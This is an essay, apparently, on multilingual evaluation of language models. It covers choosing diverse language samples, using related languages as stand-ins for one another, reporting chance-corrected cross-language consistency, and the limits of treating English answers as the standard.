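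The case for MaxSum and MaxMin over a random draw is weaker, because most of the improvement comes from not using the usual languages. Random genera came closer than either method to the true average for XLM-RoBERTa-large, and random families did so for translation. But these figures are averages over ten random samples. A single sample of random genera typically missed the topic average by about 3 points, roughly as much as MaxMin did. MaxSum and MaxMin samples do cover more grammatical variety, and MaxSum is useful for getting a pessimistic estimate.

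Adding languages to a test doesn't always make it more balanced. Ploeger and colleagues measured balance by entropy, which for a yes-or-no feature is 1 if half the languages have the feature and 0 if all or none do. The translation collection Flores-200 scored 0.72 on average, based on 105 of its languages with Grambank data, while a MaxSum sample of 20 languages scored 0.86. The share of possible feature values that a sample includes levelled off at about 20 languages.

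The best language to add in theory may be impractical to work with. For three of the five existing test collections examined, MaxSum recommended Tariana, a language from a remote part of north-western Brazil. When the choice for one collection was limited to 17 languages that people had already offered to work on, MaxSum recommended Seri, which has no known relatives.

A sample chosen only for diversity would work poorly for studying relatedness, because both rules tend to leave out languages that resemble one already chosen. Testers could instead take ten families and pick two related languages from each. The 20 languages would form 10 related pairs and 180 unrelated ones. Ideally, the two languages in some related pairs would use different scripts, and in some they would have very different amounts of training data. The mathematics test similarly includes five languages from one genus,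 Germanic.

### When one language can stand in for another

No one can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so testers sometimes have to assume that a result in Spanish also holds for Portuguese. This works well for Llama's Romance-language scores in SWORD, where predicting each language's score from the average of the other three gives an average error of 3 points. Predicting German from English, its only close relative in the test, gives an error of 21 points, and the Romance average would have been closer. Korean has no known relative in the test, but its score is within half a point of the Japanese score.

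Training data and developer support fit these results better than descent does. English has far more training text than German, while the amounts for the four Romance languages are closer to one another. Llama 3.1 officially supports neither Korean nor Japanese. A related language is a reasonable stand-in for another if it also has a similar amount of training text and the same level of support.

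*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly, because the models answered questions about each language's grammar rather than questions in that language. It used eight properties of a language to predict whether a model's accuracy would be high, middle or low. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.58 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.40 for Gemma-3-27B. Language family was the least useful of the eight properties for all three models.

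Enevoldsen and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how well prediction works. They predicted a model's score in an untested language with an error of 6 points, compared with about 10 points for a simple average. Their test consists of templates, which are school problems whose names and numbers can change. Adding results from ten templates in the new language reduced the error to 4.2 points. A language's average difficulty for all models was easier to predict, with an error of 3.2 points, or 2.4 with the ten templates.

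Individual predictions can still fail badly. The formula predicted 75 percent for Apertus-70B in English, but the model scored 23. Several large models did much worse than predicted in Estonian. Text quantity and structural distance explained 92 percent of the variation between languages, but only 23 percent of the variation in which models did unusually well or badly in which languages. A developer who wants to know how well one model performs in one language should therefore run at least a small test. Predictions for a language such as Yoruba would be riskier than these errors suggest, since none of the 15 languages is similar to it.

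*Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) studied glossing, in which a model splits words into meaningful parts and labels each one. The model's perplexity in a language, a measure of how badly it predicts the data there, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its error rate. The paper suggests that software could use perplexity to decide whether to show the model's output. Calculating perplexity still requires validation data in the language.

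*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) predicted translation scores for language pairs in Llama and Aya from a separate measure of each language, such as its MMLU score. Adding the product of the two measures didn't significantly improve the predictions. If this holds generally, testers could skip many of the 306 translation directions between 18 languages. But the product wasn't designed to detect an advantage for related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese, so the result doesn't rule one out.

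### What a consistency report should contain

A report on consistency should start by giving the accuracy in both languages and the chance-corrected agreement for each pair of languages. The table shows invented results for a test with four options per question.

| Pair | Accuracy | Agreement | Expected from accuracy | κₚ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Portuguese | 90% and 88% | 86% | 80% | 0.31 |
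| Finnish and Estonian | 85% and 60% | 67% | 53% | 0.30 |
| Spanish and Estonian | 90% and 60% | 62% | 55% | 0.15 |

By raw agreement, Finnish and Estonian look much more like the unrelated pair than like Spanish and Portuguese. After the correction, κₚ is about the same for the two related pairs and much lower for the unrelated pair. But κₚ would be a bad headline figure on its own, because it doesn't show that an Estonian speaker still gets a wrong answer 40 percent of the time.

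Mishra and colleagues pool all the questions in a group to calculate κₚ instead of averaging it over subjects, which keeps a few extreme values from distorting the result. But mixing easy and hard questions raises κₚ. Researchers can address both problems by reporting the pooled κₚ and a separate κₚ for each broad subject or level of difficulty.

The report should then give the averages for pairs within a genus, pairs from different genera of one family, and pairs from different families, along with the number of languages in each average. It should never compare a language with itself. A single overall average leaves out too much. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, Aya-Expanse-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B all had the same average consistency with English, 0.49, although their scores for Dravidian languages ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

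A health study shows why the report also needs details of the translations. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models 426 questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. In all four models, German answers were the most consistent with English ones, followed by Chinese and then Turkish. German is also the only one of the three related to English, so this could look like an effect of relatedness.

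The German questions came with the original dataset, while Google Translate produced the Turkish and Chinese ones. Native speakers checked 50 translations in each of those two languages and found 98 percent of the Chinese ones and 84 percent of the Turkish ones satisfactory. Turkish answers were inconsistent with English 2 to 6 points more often than Chinese answers, and poorer Turkish translations alone could explain a gap of that size. With only 50 examples checked, the true share of satisfactory Turkish translations could be anywhere from about 72 to 92 percent.

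If a model scores the answers, evaluators should report how well its scores agree with human judgments in each language. Schlicht and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether two answers were consistent. Its agreement with human judges, corrected for chance, was 0.71 for Chinese and 0.66 for Turkish but only 0.50 for German. Evaluators who translate answers back into English should check the translations in a similar way. When native speakers rated such translations for Gupta and colleagues, those from French scored 4.6 out of 5 and those from Persian 4.1.

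Some apparent differences in knowledge are differences in how well models follow formatting instructions. Enevoldsen and colleagues asked models to put the final answer in a box, and counted any reply without a readable answer as wrong. Models followed the instruction 94.5 percent of the time in German but 77.1 percent in Marathi. Reporting that rate separately would show how much of the gap in scores might come from formatting rather than arithmetic. The language of the instructions also matters. SWORD used English instructions for every language, while the mathematics test used instructions translated by people, which is closer to what a Marathi speaker would experience.

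### Is agreement with English the right goal?

Many tests use English as the standard. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* lists scores for older Claude models as percentages of the English score. Such a percentage can rise because the model gets worse in English. Gupta and colleagues also used English as the standard, and they suspect this is why languages written in the Latin alphabet scored highest.

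Critics could go further and argue that such tests favour English-centred answers. Suppose a Hindi answer about Indian history contains everything in the English answer plus 50% more information, all of it correct. The method checks each answer's claims against the other, so the additional facts lower the Hindi answer's score from 1 to 0.80. A developer who trained a model to improve this score would teach it to leave out such facts.

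The objection is even stronger for style. Gupta and colleagues also took 100 posts from people seeking emotional support, translated them into 30 languages and compared the models' replies. Classifiers trained on English text checked whether each reply expressed warmth, showed understanding or asked about the person's feelings. A reply counted as consistent only if it matched the English one on all three. GPT-4o scored 0.88 for Romance languages and 0.79 for Dravidian ones. But a good reply in Tamil may offer support differently, and the study gives no reason to think the English pattern suits Tamil speakers better. The researchers also didn't check whether translation preserved the empathy in a reply.

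I think the objection is right about style and custom, but it doesn't justify giving people different facts. One model in the health study called glacier milk powder an unproven hangover remedy in English but said in Turkish that it could relieve the symptoms, and no cultural difference excuses that. Other cases are less clear, such as an English answer that described three to four cups of coffee a day as moderate when the Chinese answer said one to two. Schlicht and colleagues didn't assess which answers were correct because they had reference answers only in English and German. They also note that treatments for some illnesses can vary across languages.

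Questions of fact and questions of culture therefore need separate tests. For facts, testers can check answers against a verified answer key and compare them between all pairs of languages, instead of only pairs that include English. With 31 languages, that means 465 pairs instead of 30, including related pairs such as Punjabi and Hindi.

Translated tests such as MMMLU are suited to measuring agreement between languages because the questions match, but they keep the subject matter of an American exam. A test such as INCLUDE, which takes questions from local exams, covers what people in each place learn. Its questions differ between languages, so it can measure accuracy but generally not agreement. A lower score in one language may also just mean that the local exam was harder.

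For mathematics, Enevoldsen and colleagues compromised by keeping the reasoning in each problem the same while having native speakers adapt currencies, units, numerals and cultural references. They could also generate new versions of the problems, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering published questions. Models scored 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the originals, and the drop ranged from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian. The gap in scores between languages can therefore depend on whether a test uses old questions or new ones.

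A test of customs and local rules can name the country and vary it separately from the language. Testers could ask for the police emergency number in the United States and in Japan, once in English and once in Japanese. The right answers are 911 and 110, whichever language the question is in. If a model answers 911 all four times, its English and Japanese answers agree perfectly, but it has given the wrong number for Japan in both languages.
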